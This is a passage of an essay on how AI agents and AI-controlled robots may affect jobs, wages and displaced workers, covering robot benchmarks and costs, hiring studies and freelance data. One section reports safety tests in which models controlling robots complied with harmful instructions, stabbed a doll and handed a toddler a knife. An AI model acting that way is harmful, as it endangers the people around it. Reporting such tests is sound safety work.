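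The newest models do better, but not on everything. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark. Robots' Last Exam, a test released on November 28, uses workplace scenes such as making milk tea, brewing coffee and working a till. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored zero on its manipulation tasks (新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026)).

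The most commercially useful result may come from a robot that ran without an AI model controlling it. A research team had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs for a two-armed robot, then ran the programs without the model. They succeeded in 221 of 240 attempts (92 percent) across eight tasks, EconoTimes reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026). These programs are narrow automation, but a generalist agent did the engineering. If agents can write such programs cheaply, factories could automate many small tasks that were never worth an engineer's time, long before any robot can do any task it is given.

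### Speed, supervision and cost

A robot can succeed at a task and still be too slow to be useful. Astra has to pause for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. When someone used it to control a four-legged robot's legs directly, at 50 commands a second, it could not keep up and the robot ran for only five seconds.

According to Playground, each completed task on the hardest real-robot tests takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model fees. Since nine in ten attempts fail, each attempt must take about three minutes and cost about $11.50, or $230 an hour. Playground projects that in a year, if progress continues at its pace since September, the best model would complete nine in ten of these tasks, taking about three minutes and costing $12 for each. All of that improvement would come from failing less often. A person paid $25 an hour costs $1.25 for three minutes, so model fees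 would still have to fall about tenfold to match that, before counting the cost of the robot. Easier tasks cost less. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, paid about $5 per attempt at choosing and handling objects. On the harder version, Astra succeeded in 90 percent of attempts, compared with 30 percent for conventional control software.

Fees matter less if the robot runs a program that an agent has already written, but then the cost of human help becomes important. Suppose a robot attempts one task a minute and a person spends three minutes fixing each failure.

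robots per person = 60 / (attempts per hour × failure rate × minutes per repair)

At 92 percent reliability, each robot takes up about 14 minutes of a person's time every hour, so one person can look after four robots. At 99 percent, one person can look after 33. The next table adds invented but plausible prices for the other costs, and assumes that the robot works at half human speed and the person earns $25 an hour.

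| | 92% reliable | 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Robot ($60,000 over 10,000 hours) | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Repairs and parts | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Computing | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Share of the person's wage | $6.25 | $0.75 |
| Cost per hour of robot time | $15.25 | $9.75 |
| Cost per hour of human work replaced | $30.50 | $19.50 |

At half speed, the less reliable robot costs more than the $25 worker it would replace, and the more reliable one costs less. At full human speed, each robot would do twice as much work in an hour but fail twice as often and need twice as much of the person's time. If the other hourly costs stayed the same, the totals would be about $21.50 for the less reliable robot and $10.50 for the more reliable one, so both would be cheaper than the worker. At half speed, an employer would lose money on robots that succeed 92 percent of the time, which is one reason impressive demonstrations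 often don't lead to sales.

### What slows robots and not software

Robots take longer to test than office agents, which a developer can run on thousands of documents at once. A robot works in real time, and someone has to reset the objects after each attempt. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* lists the expense of running tests among the main reasons progress in robotics is hard to measure. The RoboDojo benchmark allows 50 attempts at each simulated task but only ten at each real one, and three people then score the recordings.

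Robots have also had far less to learn from than language models, since people have put trillions of words online but very few recordings of how hard to grip a wet plate. This shortage of data looks like a smaller obstacle than it did a year ago. GPT-6.2 Astra beat models trained on robot demonstrations, so some of what it had learned from other data must have carried over. Playground finds that Astra and Fable 5.2 are much better at controlling robots than their coding ability would predict, and suggests that their developers may have begun training them specifically for it.

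Robots' mistakes are harder to undo than those of office agents. A user can discard an office agent's bad draft, but Zhang and colleagues' tests on real robots damaged equipment. Robocurve also tested whether models would obey harmful instructions, such as mixing bleach with ammonia or putting a can of compressed air on a stove. According to 金融界's *GPT-6 Astra有害任务完成率62%，机械臂拼图仅成功2次* (2026), Astra completed 62 percent of these tasks. It also stabbed a baby doll 17 times (Leong 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*).

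A robot can be dangerous without any malicious instruction if the model controlling it misunderstands its surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in everyday situations, first described in text and then with a simulated robot to control. The models almost always behaved well in text, but Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs when it controlled the robot. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so real accidents should be much rarer, but a care home would want better evidence of safety than good behaviour in text. Many employers will probably first use robots where customers, patients and children can't reach them.

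Manufacturers also have to build the robots. A company can run an improved office agent wherever it has spare computing power, but each robot needs motors, joints and hands, and someone to repair them when they wear out. If manufacturers built 100,000 general-purpose robots in the first year and doubled their output every year after that, which would be very fast for heavy machinery, they would not reach a total of 10 million until the seventh year. Existing robots would receive better software overnight, so early buyers might see their machines learn new tasks quickly, but each robot could still work in only one place at a time.

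Williams points out that Astra is far too big to run on board a robot, so a robot would probably still need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed. Researchers disagree about whether general-purpose models will replace specialised ones or work alongside them. This makes little difference to someone looking for manual work, since an employer can buy both in the same machine.

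### How long manual work might stay open

For decades, forecasters have predicted general-purpose robots too early. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who in 2005 expected a robot in every Korean household by 2020. This record is a good reason to distrust any predicted date, but a weaker reason to expect another forty years of waiting, because robots at the time of those forecasts could not attempt tasks they hadn't been trained on.

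Playground measures progress by the odds that the best model outscores an older one called π0. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. On the five benchmarks it has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in three months. Precision also improved sharply after a year of no measurable progress. If clumsiness holds robots back in most manual tasks, fixing it could open many of those tasks to them at about the same time, much as better use of professional software may have opened many design tasks to AI.

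Most of the recent jump, however, came from two models released eight days apart, which is very little to extrapolate from. At the slower two-year pace, Playground projects that the best model will finish only about a quarter of the hardest tasks in a year. The two projections differ greatly on how soon robots will become capable, but even the faster one leaves the problems of cost, safety and manufacturing. Agents therefore seem likely to take over much office work several years before robots take over much manual work, and displaced office workers would spend those years looking for manual jobs.

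### What newcomers would do to manual wages

Whether the newcomers lower pay depends on how fast demand for manual work grows compared with the number of people offering to do it. In a simple model,

new wage / old wage = (growth in demand / growth in workers)^(1/ε)

Growth in demand is the number of workers employers would now hire at the old wage divided by the number they hired before, and ε measures how readily they hire more people when wages fall. Suppose an economy has 60 manual workers and 40 office workers. AI replaces ten of the office workers, who all move into manual work, so the number of manual workers rises to 70.

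| Growth in demand for manual work | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −27% | −14% | −7% |
| 10% | −11% | −6% | −3% |
| 20% | +6% | +3% | +1% |

Demand has to grow by about 17 percent to keep wages where they were. It might grow that much, since cheap office work would leave companies and households with more money for building, repairs, meals and care. But demand could grow too slowly if people who lost office jobs stop eating out and hiring cleaners, and most of the savings from AI go to people who spend little of them on manual services.

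Newcomers would not spread evenly across manual jobs either. An electrician needs years of training and often a licence, and a 55-year-old accountant is unlikely to become a roofer. People who need money next month are more likely to try warehouses, deliveries, kitchens and care work. Suppose 20 of the 60 manual workers are in jobs that anybody can start quickly, and all ten newcomers go there. The number of workers in those jobs rises from 20 to 30. If ε is 1 and demand doesn't grow, their pay falls by a third, while electricians' pay doesn't change. Handloom weaving also became overcrowded because it was easy to enter.

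AI could make even skilled trades easier to enter. Astra's mahjong result suggests that the model can often identify what needs doing before it can do the work itself. An apprentice could wear a camera and an earpiece while a model identified the faulty part and talked them through replacing it. That would help a laid-off office worker become useful in months rather than years, but it would also let more people compete for the job, as scanners did for inventory clerk jobs.

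A displaced worker has to choose between these jobs without knowing when robots will be able to do them. Someone who starts a four-year electrical apprenticeship in 2027 will earn little until 2031 and will need several good years after that for the training to pay off. If robots took over the work in 2033, that could be a disaster for them, even if older electricians had done well before then. A warehouse job pays less than a trained electrician's but starts at once, and a worker who takes one loses much less if robots take over in 2030.

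## Whether workers are still moving to other work

Both sides expect employers to advertise fewer of the jobs that AI can do, so a shortage of openings for translators or junior analysts can't show which side is right. They disagree about whether people who lose such jobs can still move to other work, and researchers could test this with four measurements.

| What to measure | If workers can still move | If other work is closing to them |
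|---|---|---|
| Time out of work after losing an exposed job | About the same as after other layoffs | Longer |
| Pay in the next job | Recovers as much as after past layoffs | Recovers less |
| Pay of people already doing that work | Little change | Falls |
| Openings in less exposed work | Grow | Stay flat or fall too |

Workers usually lose income after losing a job for any reason, so the effect of AI is the extra loss compared with other laid-off workers. If workers who lost jobs to AI regain 75 percent of their old pay within two years and other laid-off workers regain 90 percent, the extra loss is 15 percentage points. But this comparison could show no extra loss if the workers displaced by AI take so many warehouse jobs that pay there drops and both groups regain only 75 percent. A good study would therefore also include people who lost jobs before AI agents arrived.

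Most of the evidence so far is about hiring. There is much less about what became of the people whom employers no longer hire.

### Hiring at companies exposed to AI agents

Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, looked for the effect of AI agents in 34.8 million American job advertisements. They didn't know which companies used agents, so they inferred each company's exposure from its share price:

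1. They measured weekly growth in agent use with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. They counted a response as agent use if it ended with the model calling a software tool, for example to run code or query a database.
2. For each of 1,784 listed companies, they estimated how strongly the share price tended to rise, relative to the market, in weeks when agent use grew quickly.
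3. They checked whether the more exposed companies went on to advertise fewer jobs.

Borri and colleagues found that a company whose exposure to AI agents was one standard deviation higher had 2.11 percent lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.20 percent lower growth over the next nine. Exposure to AI use in general did not predict this growth once they controlled for exposure to agents.

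A company's share price might have changed because investors already expected it to change its hiring, so Borri and colleagues also studied a single event. On 29 September 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, which made agents much more capable. Before that date, the trend in job advertisements was not measurably different at more exposed companies. Afterwards, growth in advertisements at these companies was lower in every month, by 4.73 percent over the first six months for each standard deviation of exposure. After they also adjusted for general AI exposure, the gap was 4.15 percent, or about 82 fewer advertisements out of 2,006 at an average company.

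Advertisements for jobs requiring at least six years' experience did not fall measurably, while those for jobs requiring less grew 4.87 percent more slowly. Advertisements with junior titles did no worse than the same companies' other advertisements, so the slowdown was not limited to beginners' jobs. An employee with three years' experience who lost her job would also have found fewer openings at these companies. Advertisements for jobs where applicants were expected to use AI tools also held up better, but they were only 2.3 percent of the total.

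Over the first six months after the release, job advertising fell by about 6 percent at the most exposed quarter of the companies and rose by about 1 percent at the least exposed quarter. Over nine months, it fell by about 1 percent at the most exposed and rose by about 7 percent at the least exposed. Some of the improvement between the two periods may be seasonal. Still, companies with little exposure were advertising more jobs, which fits the old pattern of workers moving to other work, though nobody knows who got those jobs.

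The size of these effects should be treated with caution. Each company's exposure is estimated from about 26 weeks of share prices, which move for many reasons. Of ten broad industries, consumer durables, such as cars and furniture, had the highest average exposure, which is a surprising result for a measure of exposure to AI agents. Companies with higher exposure did mention agents more often in later financial reports, but the difference was small. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure raised the chance of a mention by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 5.5 percent.

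The timing is also odd, because the gap in advertising narrowed from a peak of 7.6 percent in January 2026 to about 5.4 percent in June, while agent use on OpenRouter grew thirteenfold. If companies were replacing new employees with agents in proportion to their use of agents, the gap should have kept growing. Perhaps companies stopped hiring in anticipation of what agents would do, or perhaps OpenRouter's growth is a poor measure of use at large companies, since the service handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI text.

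The study also compares companies with each other, so it can't show whether the total number of openings fell. Listed companies placed only about 18 percent of the advertisements in the full data, and some of the missing jobs could have appeared at private firms. The event study makes a coincidence less likely, but it is much stronger evidence that agents changed which companies were hiring than that they reduced hiring overall.

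Health had the lowest average exposure to AI of the ten industries, and people often name health care as a refuge from it. But within health, each standard deviation of additional exposure was associated with 7.50 percent lower growth in a company's job advertisements, a larger reduction than in any other sector. The category includes drug makers and equipment manufacturers as well as hospitals, so this is not evidence that nurses are finding fewer jobs. It suggests that office workers who move to health companies may still be exposed to AI.

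### Young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, counted employees instead of job advertisements. They used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, while it rose by about 10 percent in the other three-fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

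As a rough estimate from these figures, job growth in other occupations offset about two-thirds of this age group's losses in exposed ones. The group's total employment fell by about 2 percent, which implies that a little over half worked in exposed occupations at the start. For every 100 young workers in 2022, exposed occupations therefore lost about six jobs and other occupations gained about four.

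The two-thirds figure may be too low. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators often took restaurant jobs, but the ADP sample has too few restaurants and shops. It also leaves out firms that opened after 2021, so it would miss someone who would once have become a junior programmer and now works in a new café. However, employment of workers aged 35 to 40 rose by 11 percent at the same firms, so young people fell well behind even though their total employment barely shrank.

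Employers made this adjustment mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them, and base pay didn't diverge in the same way. Few of the people affected lost a job, so most aren't displaced workers in the usual sense. How they fare depends on whether a different first job leads to an equally good career.

AI may not be the whole cause. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for how much education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Some economists blame higher interest rates instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates affect employment generally but don't explain well why entry-level hiring suffered so much more. The gap kept widening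 long after rates had peaked. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help with tasks they do themselves. AI explains that difference better than interest rates do, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and not an estimate of AI's effect.

Their finding about older workers can be consistent with that of Borri and colleagues, who found fewer openings for people with several years' experience, because a fall in hiring appears in job advertisements long before it noticeably reduces the number of people employed. If a company normally replaces a tenth of its mid-career staff each year and cuts that hiring by 5 percent, its mid-career workforce shrinks by only half a percent in the first year.

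### Calm averages

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has looked for the effects of AI across the whole American labour market. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. But the Budget Lab's researchers wrote in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the labour market was "characterized broadly by stability" in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing, but not fast enough to indicate a massive shift.

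The Budget Lab also measured how long people from highly exposed jobs stay unemployed, which is closer to the test in the table. Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* reports that this duration had not changed, and Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* summarizes a later analysis that again found it stable. This is evidence against a large increase in the time displaced workers take to find another job.

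If the average time that unemployed people from exposed occupations take to find work has not risen, that is only weak evidence against a small problem. Suppose they normally take 20 weeks, but 5 percent of them lost their jobs to AI and take 40. The average rises to 21 weeks, which is easy to miss in a national survey. The measure also leaves out people who never got a first job in an exposed occupation, because somebody who failed to become an analyst does not count as an unemployed analyst. If employers are mostly cutting entry-level hiring, the measure misses many of the people affected.

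In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect of chatbots on either, and could rule out all but small average effects. Danish records are better than American ones for this purpose because they cover everyone and follow people from job to job. But the data ended in 2024, before agents were in wide use, so the study covers workers who had a chatbot to help them and can't show what happens when an employer has an agent to do the job.

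Employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Figures like these support Noah Smith's argument that AI is still not taking people's jobs, and they count against the boldest predictions of job losses. But the 4 percent combines a sharp fall for the youngest workers with growth for everyone else, and that growth is little help to someone looking for a first job.

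### Freelancers with fewer places to go

Freelancers should feel a change in demand sooner than employees, because a client can stop placing orders at any time. They can also change fields without resigning or moving house. A freelance market is therefore a good place to check whether people who lose one kind of work can find a related kind.

The number of projects on Upwork, the largest freelance platform, fell in 11 of the 12 main categories in 2025, according to a count of more than 2.2 million projects reported in Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Projects fell by 32 percent in writing, 27 percent in IT and networking, and 20 percent in translation, so a writer who switched to translation or IT would have moved from one shrinking market to another. If each category had independently had an even chance of growing or shrinking, the chance of at least 11 shrinking would have been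 about one in 300, so the declines had a common cause.

AI is a plausible cause, and Upwork's managers say it has reduced demand for contracts worth $500 or less. But Upwork is also getting fewer new clients because of changes to Google's search engine, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*, and the company cites a weak labour market as well. A platform that attracts fewer clients would lose projects in every category even if AI had no effect.

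Beginners have lost the most work. Entry-level projects made up nearly 15 percent of the total in 2024 and less than 9 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026 their number fell by a further 29.3 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for all projects. Someone from another field would use these small jobs to build a record, and nearly half of new AI-related IT projects require an expert.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied how Upwork's clients choose among freelancers, using data on 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They trained a model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win, using the hourly rate and everything in the profile, including education, work history and clients' reviews. They then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction, and whether, after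 ChatGPT appeared, its contribution changed more in the fields most exposed to AI.

In the fields most exposed to AI, the importance of qualifications, experience and reputation fell by about 7.8 percent relative to a field with no exposure, while the importance of price rose by about 1.1 percent. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that cheaper freelancers in exposed fields won about 3.2 percent more contracts than expected from the earlier trend over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, and about 7.9 percent more from mid-2025 to early 2026. Demand in those fields fell by about 7 percent.

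These changes are modest, and a good profile still has most of the effect it had before. Siddiq and Zhang's explanation is that clients think AI makes freelancers' work more alike. This seems more likely than the alternative, that clients have stopped trusting profiles because AI now writes everyone's. Reputation comes from clients' reviews, which a freelancer can't simply rewrite, yet its importance fell about as much as that of the freelancer's own description (2.9 and 2.8 percent). Their explanation also fits an earlier study, summarized in INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, in which the highest-earning freelancers lost the most work and pay.

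This makes it easier for a laid-off copywriter with no record as a researcher to compete with experienced researchers, but only if she charges less, and the researchers then have to charge less too. Siddiq and Zhang could not see anyone who closed their Upwork account before March 2026, so their results leave out people who gave up on the platform and what they did next.

Demand for some new work is growing. A November 2026 study with Upwork in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* series found that clients were asking for AI skills in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) points out that, after adjusting for the type of work and the month, fixed budgets were about 52 percent higher for AI-related projects than for others, but hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher. AI-related hourly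 contracts also took about 41 percent more hours. These figures come from different sets of contracts, but together they suggest that the bigger budgets mostly pay for more work rather than higher rates.

Huxiu reports a similar pattern in contracts for generative AI and creative production. Their number rose by 90 percent in the year to early 2026, while revenue per contract fell by 13 percent, so total spending on them rose by about 65 percent. Demand for people to do this new work did increase, but the work is a small part of a market that is shrinking overall. Both companies that published the November study would also like freelancers to believe in this demand. OpenAI sells the AI, and Upwork cut its 2026 revenue forecast by about 5 percent because it expected AI to automate work faster.

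### Pay in the work people move into

If displaced workers were crowding into other occupations, pay there should be falling, but neither Borri and colleagues nor Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured pay in the jobs people take instead. Their results mainly concern work that people are leaving or no longer entering. Borri and colleagues found no decline in advertised wages at exposed companies, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted the number of young workers they employed but not their base pay.

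Average advertised wages can also be misleading. If a company advertises five jobs at $50,000 and five at $80,000, the average is $65,000. If it then stops advertising two of the lower-paid jobs, the average rises to $68,750, though neither salary has changed. Since the missing advertisements are mostly for less senior jobs, the average could hide falling wages in the remaining ones.

The accounting firm PwC used more than a billion job advertisements from around the world to try to separate jobs that AI makes harder to enter from jobs that it makes easier to enter. SmarterArticles reports that in 22 percent of the advertised jobs, AI takes over routine tasks and leaves people the more expert ones. Advertised pay in these jobs has risen 37 percent since 2021. In another 52 percent, including software development and loan officers' work, AI takes over the expert tasks, which lets more people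 do the job. Advertised pay in these jobs has risen 26 percent. Autor and Thompson's work on expertise would predict this difference.

New tasks don't always pay well either. Clients now hire people to repair bad AI-generated work, an example of the reinstatement effect. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, reports from a Guardian article that listings for such jobs have risen by 87 percent. But freelancers complain that clients offer very little for this work. A client who has paid almost nothing for a draft may not see why fixing it should cost as much as writing it, even if the repair takes as long.

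Competition for freelance work may be increasing. In a survey of 2,400 skilled American office workers, Upwork (2026) found that the share who freelance rose from 28 to 38 percent in a year. The company sees this as a sign that AI has made good judgment more valuable, but it could equally mean that people can't get permanent jobs. The rise is so large that some of it may come from differences in who answered the survey. But if even half of it is real, many more people are competing for freelance work while Upwork's clients post fewer projects.

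People who lose regular jobs have also turned to driving and delivery work. The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) argues that AI is taking away this fallback too. The ride-hailing company Uber has warned that self-driving taxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run". This is a prediction, and someone who starts driving tomorrow may still have years of work. But it is an example of office automation threatening a worker's old job while self-driving vehicles threaten the work she could fall back on.

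### Using AI for other people's tasks

AI may also make it easier for workers to move to other work. In the OpenAI report *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) studied how often people use ChatGPT for tasks outside their own occupation. They had ChatGPT match more than 800,000 work-related messages from Americans in eight fields, including sales, design, engineering and law, to activities in the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation does.

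About 61.5 percent of the work messages concerned tasks that nearly everyone does, such as writing emails. Another 21.8 percent concerned tasks specific to the user's own occupation, and 16.8 percent concerned another occupation's tasks. The report's headline figure of 43.5 percent is this last group's share of the occupation-specific messages.

The share reached 77 percent for customer service staff and 75 percent for designers. A high share doesn't necessarily mean that a worker has taken on a lot of new work. If most of a customer service worker's tasks count as general, the few occupation-specific messages left will mostly belong to other occupations.

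Even so, people are trying things they would once have passed to a colleague. A salesperson can explore a customer dataset that an analyst used to handle, and a marketer can fix a website without waiting for a developer. This could help someone who loses a sales job find one in data analysis, but it could also leave the analyst with less to do. Whether people gain or lose depends partly on which fields the tasks move from and to. Engineering tasks made up 7.4 percent of messages from people in other fields, marketing tasks 8.9 percent, and design tasks only 1.7 percent, which suggests that outsiders are taking on much more of engineers' and marketers' work than of designers'.

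In September OpenAI published a follow-up, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), about whether people keep doing these tasks. Most people who used ChatGPT for a particular outside task in one month did not do so again the next month, but 23.6 percent did, compared with 8.4 percent of similar people who had not used it for that task in the first month, according to ifeng's *OpenAI最新研究* (2026). Among about 6,200 employees, outside tasks that they had tried before rose from 13.1 percent of their AI activity in April to 25.9 percent in July. Some of this growth is automatic, because the longer researchers track someone, the more tasks count as tried before.

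OpenAI has an obvious interest in the finding that its product broadens people's jobs instead of eliminating them. The numbers may well be right, but they measure something quite different from changing jobs. Everyone in the sample already had a job, and asking for help with a contract is not the same as getting hired to write one. Chin and Richmond are careful to present the results as evidence that the division of work is shifting, not as estimates of which occupations will gain or lose jobs, and they note that specialists may still be needed to check what outsiders produce.

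### Following the people who lost their jobs

Before researchers can find out whether workers displaced by AI are recovering, they have to identify them. This was easier with telephone operators, because cities switched to dialling on known dates. A company that lays people off while investing in AI may be replacing them with AI, freeing up money to pay for it, or using it as an excuse. According to Briefly, Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 as it expanded its use of AI, but said it was reducing bureaucracy.

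In a poll of 1,250 employed adults, 6 percent said they had found jobs that AI created and 9 percent reported promotions connected with it, while Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports that about 3 percent of workers lost jobs. Because the poll included only people with jobs, it left out anyone who had lost work to AI and had not found more. What happens to those people would distinguish the two views.

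The poll was also far too small for this purpose, since 3 percent of 1,250 is about 38 people. Suppose that 70 percent of workers who lose jobs for other reasons are back at work within a year, but only 65 percent of those who lose them to AI. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need nearly 1,400 people in each group. If 3 percent of workers have lost jobs to AI, researchers would have to survey about 46,000 people to find that many who had. Payroll and tax records cover enough people, but they don't show why someone was laid off, so researchers would have to combine them with evidence on which employers adopted agents and when.

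They would also need to measure how exposed each worker's likely next jobs are to AI. The networks of job changes that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues built could identify those jobs, and tests of current agents could show how much of each one AI can already do. If workers whose likely next jobs are exposed take longer to recover than workers who lost similar jobs but have less exposed options, that would be good evidence that AI is closing off the jobs displaced workers would otherwise move to.

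Some of the evidence will take years to gather. Someone who lost a job to an agent in January 2026 had only five months to find another before the latest payroll data ended. Ten-year results like those for the telephone operators would not be available for that worker until 2036.

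## How the answer changes forecasts of jobs and wages

Nearly every forecast of jobs and wages assumes something about whether displaced workers will find other work, and the assumption is often hard to spot. A forecaster can make it just by choosing which past technologies to compare with AI.

### Four technologies or 200 machines

Suppose a forecaster knew nothing about AI except that it was a new technology, and that no earlier technology had ended the movement of workers to new tasks. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century what to conclude from an unbroken record like this. According to his rule of succession, after n cases without a break,

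chance that the next case is a break = 1 / (n + 2)

The rule first treats every possible rate of breaks, from never to always, as equally likely. Each case without a break then makes the high rates less likely. Four technologies in a row would leave the pattern intact only one time in 16 if half of all such technologies broke it, but about two times in three if a tenth did. The formula gives the average of all the possible rates, with more weight on those that fit the record better.

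Steam, electricity, the internal combustion engine and computers did not end the pattern of automation moving workers from one task to another. With four general-purpose technologies and no break, Laplace's rule of succession gives a one in six chance that the next one breaks the pattern. The estimate depends on what the forecaster counts. If the forecaster counts 200 narrow machines, such as the power loom and the Linotype, the chance that the next machine breaks the pattern is one in 202. If the forecaster counts 200 years without a break, a version of the same rule gives a chance of about 5 percent that one comes in the next ten years.

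The answer also depends on what counts as a break. If it means that most of the displaced people ended up with worse pay or no work, then the handloom weavers, the older telephone operators and the workers in areas with many robots could all count. With breaks in the record, the rule is (breaks + 1) / (n + 2), so three breaks in three cases give an 80 percent chance of a break in the next one. This figure is probably too high because historians tend to study the most painful cases, but it shows that changing the definition can change the estimate a lot without any new facts about AI.

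None of these numbers is very reliable on its own. The rule gives one in two before any cases are counted, so the one in six depends much more on that starting assumption than on the four technologies. The one in 202 is based on more data, but all of it concerns machines that could not do the displaced worker's next job, and the dispute is about whether AI agents could. Knowing how something works can also matter more than counting how often it has happened. Laplace applied his rule to the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow, but added that anyone who understood the movements of the sun and planets should be far more confident.

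The numbers are more useful as starting points. To update one, a forecaster turns it into odds and multiplies by how much more likely the new evidence is if the pattern is ending than if it isn't. Suppose the past year's results, with one model doing much of the work in banking, accounting and programming tests, are five times as likely if the pattern is ending. A forecaster who started at one in six, or odds of 1 to 5, moves to even odds, or 50 percent. One who started at one in 202 moves to only 2.4 percent, and would need evidence 40 times stronger to reach 50. Two people who agree about every benchmark can therefore still give very different probabilities. One in six seems the better starting point, because general-purpose technologies at least resemble AI in having many uses.

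### Replacement jobs as an input

A formal model can represent the disputed assumption as a single number. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) scores 236 American occupations for exposure to AI agents. It multiplies each task's importance by AI's ability to do it, by how far an agent could do it without handing work back to a person, and by how widely employers in the region have adopted agents. In the San Francisco Bay Area, about 580,000 people work in the administrative, financial and legal occupations that pass the paper's threshold for moderate risk by 2027.

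Gupta and Kumar then suppose that 10, 20 or 30 percent of these workers lose their positions within three years, and that new roles replace 50 to 80 percent of the lost ones. They describe the replacement range as a plausible bound consistent with Acemoglu and Restrepo's history of new tasks, not as a figure those economists reported. The table uses their middle case of 116,000 lost positions and adds two other replacement rates.

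| Share of lost positions replaced | Where the rate comes from | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for 1947–1987 | 2,000 |
| 80% | Top of Gupta and Kumar's range | 23,000 |
| 50% | Bottom of the range, and the estimates for 1987–2017 | 58,000 |
| 2% | One reviewer for every fifty agents | 114,000 |

The historical rates measure demand for labour, not the number of jobs, so they are only a rough guide. The last rate comes from an example in Gupta and Kumar's introduction, in which one person catches the errors of fifty bookkeeping agents. If each agent replaces one bookkeeper, reviewing creates one job for every fifty lost. Other new roles would add to that, but replacing 50 percent of the lost jobs would take 24 more jobs for every reviewer.

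Gupta and Kumar expect new roles that include monitoring agents, checking their work and redesigning office routines around them. Each role exists because of something today's agents do badly, so people might not keep these jobs for long. As evidence for the roles, Gupta and Kumar cite about 3,000 American listings on the job site Indeed for AI reviewers and AI workflow designers, but their middle case requires at least 58,000 new jobs in the Bay Area alone.

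How fast companies adopt agents seems to matter even more. In the Bay Area, the share of occupations above the risk threshold in 2027 is 2.5 percent if adoption is slow and 87.3 percent if it is fast. But the formula behind these figures puts adoption at 69 percent in the slow case and 89 percent in the fast one, a much smaller difference. Most occupations score so close to the threshold that a modest rise in adoption pushes nearly all of them over it. Even with slow adoption, the share above the threshold reaches 69.9 percent by 2030. The share of jobs reported as "at risk" by a certain year can therefore depend mostly on where researchers set the threshold.

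In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the labour share is about 60 percent with new tasks and about 40 percent without them. At the lower share, the economy would have to be 50 percent larger to pay the same total in wages. The paper assumes that new tasks are as productive as the ones machines took over, so creating them mainly moves income from owners to workers. It also lowers output slightly in the simulation, because workers save less of their income than owners do and the economy builds less capital.

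### Why Acemoglu and GATE disagree

Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only 0.93 to 1.16 percent to American GDP in total over ten years, or up to 1.56 percent with an investment boom. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites these figures along with a Goldman Sachs estimate of 7 percent for world GDP. Epoch AI's GATE model can produce growth of more than 20 percent in a single year.

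Acemoglu's calculation is short. About 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, and for about 23 percent of those it will be profitable to use AI within ten years, which makes about 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of these tasks, and labour is 57 percent of their total cost:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7 percent

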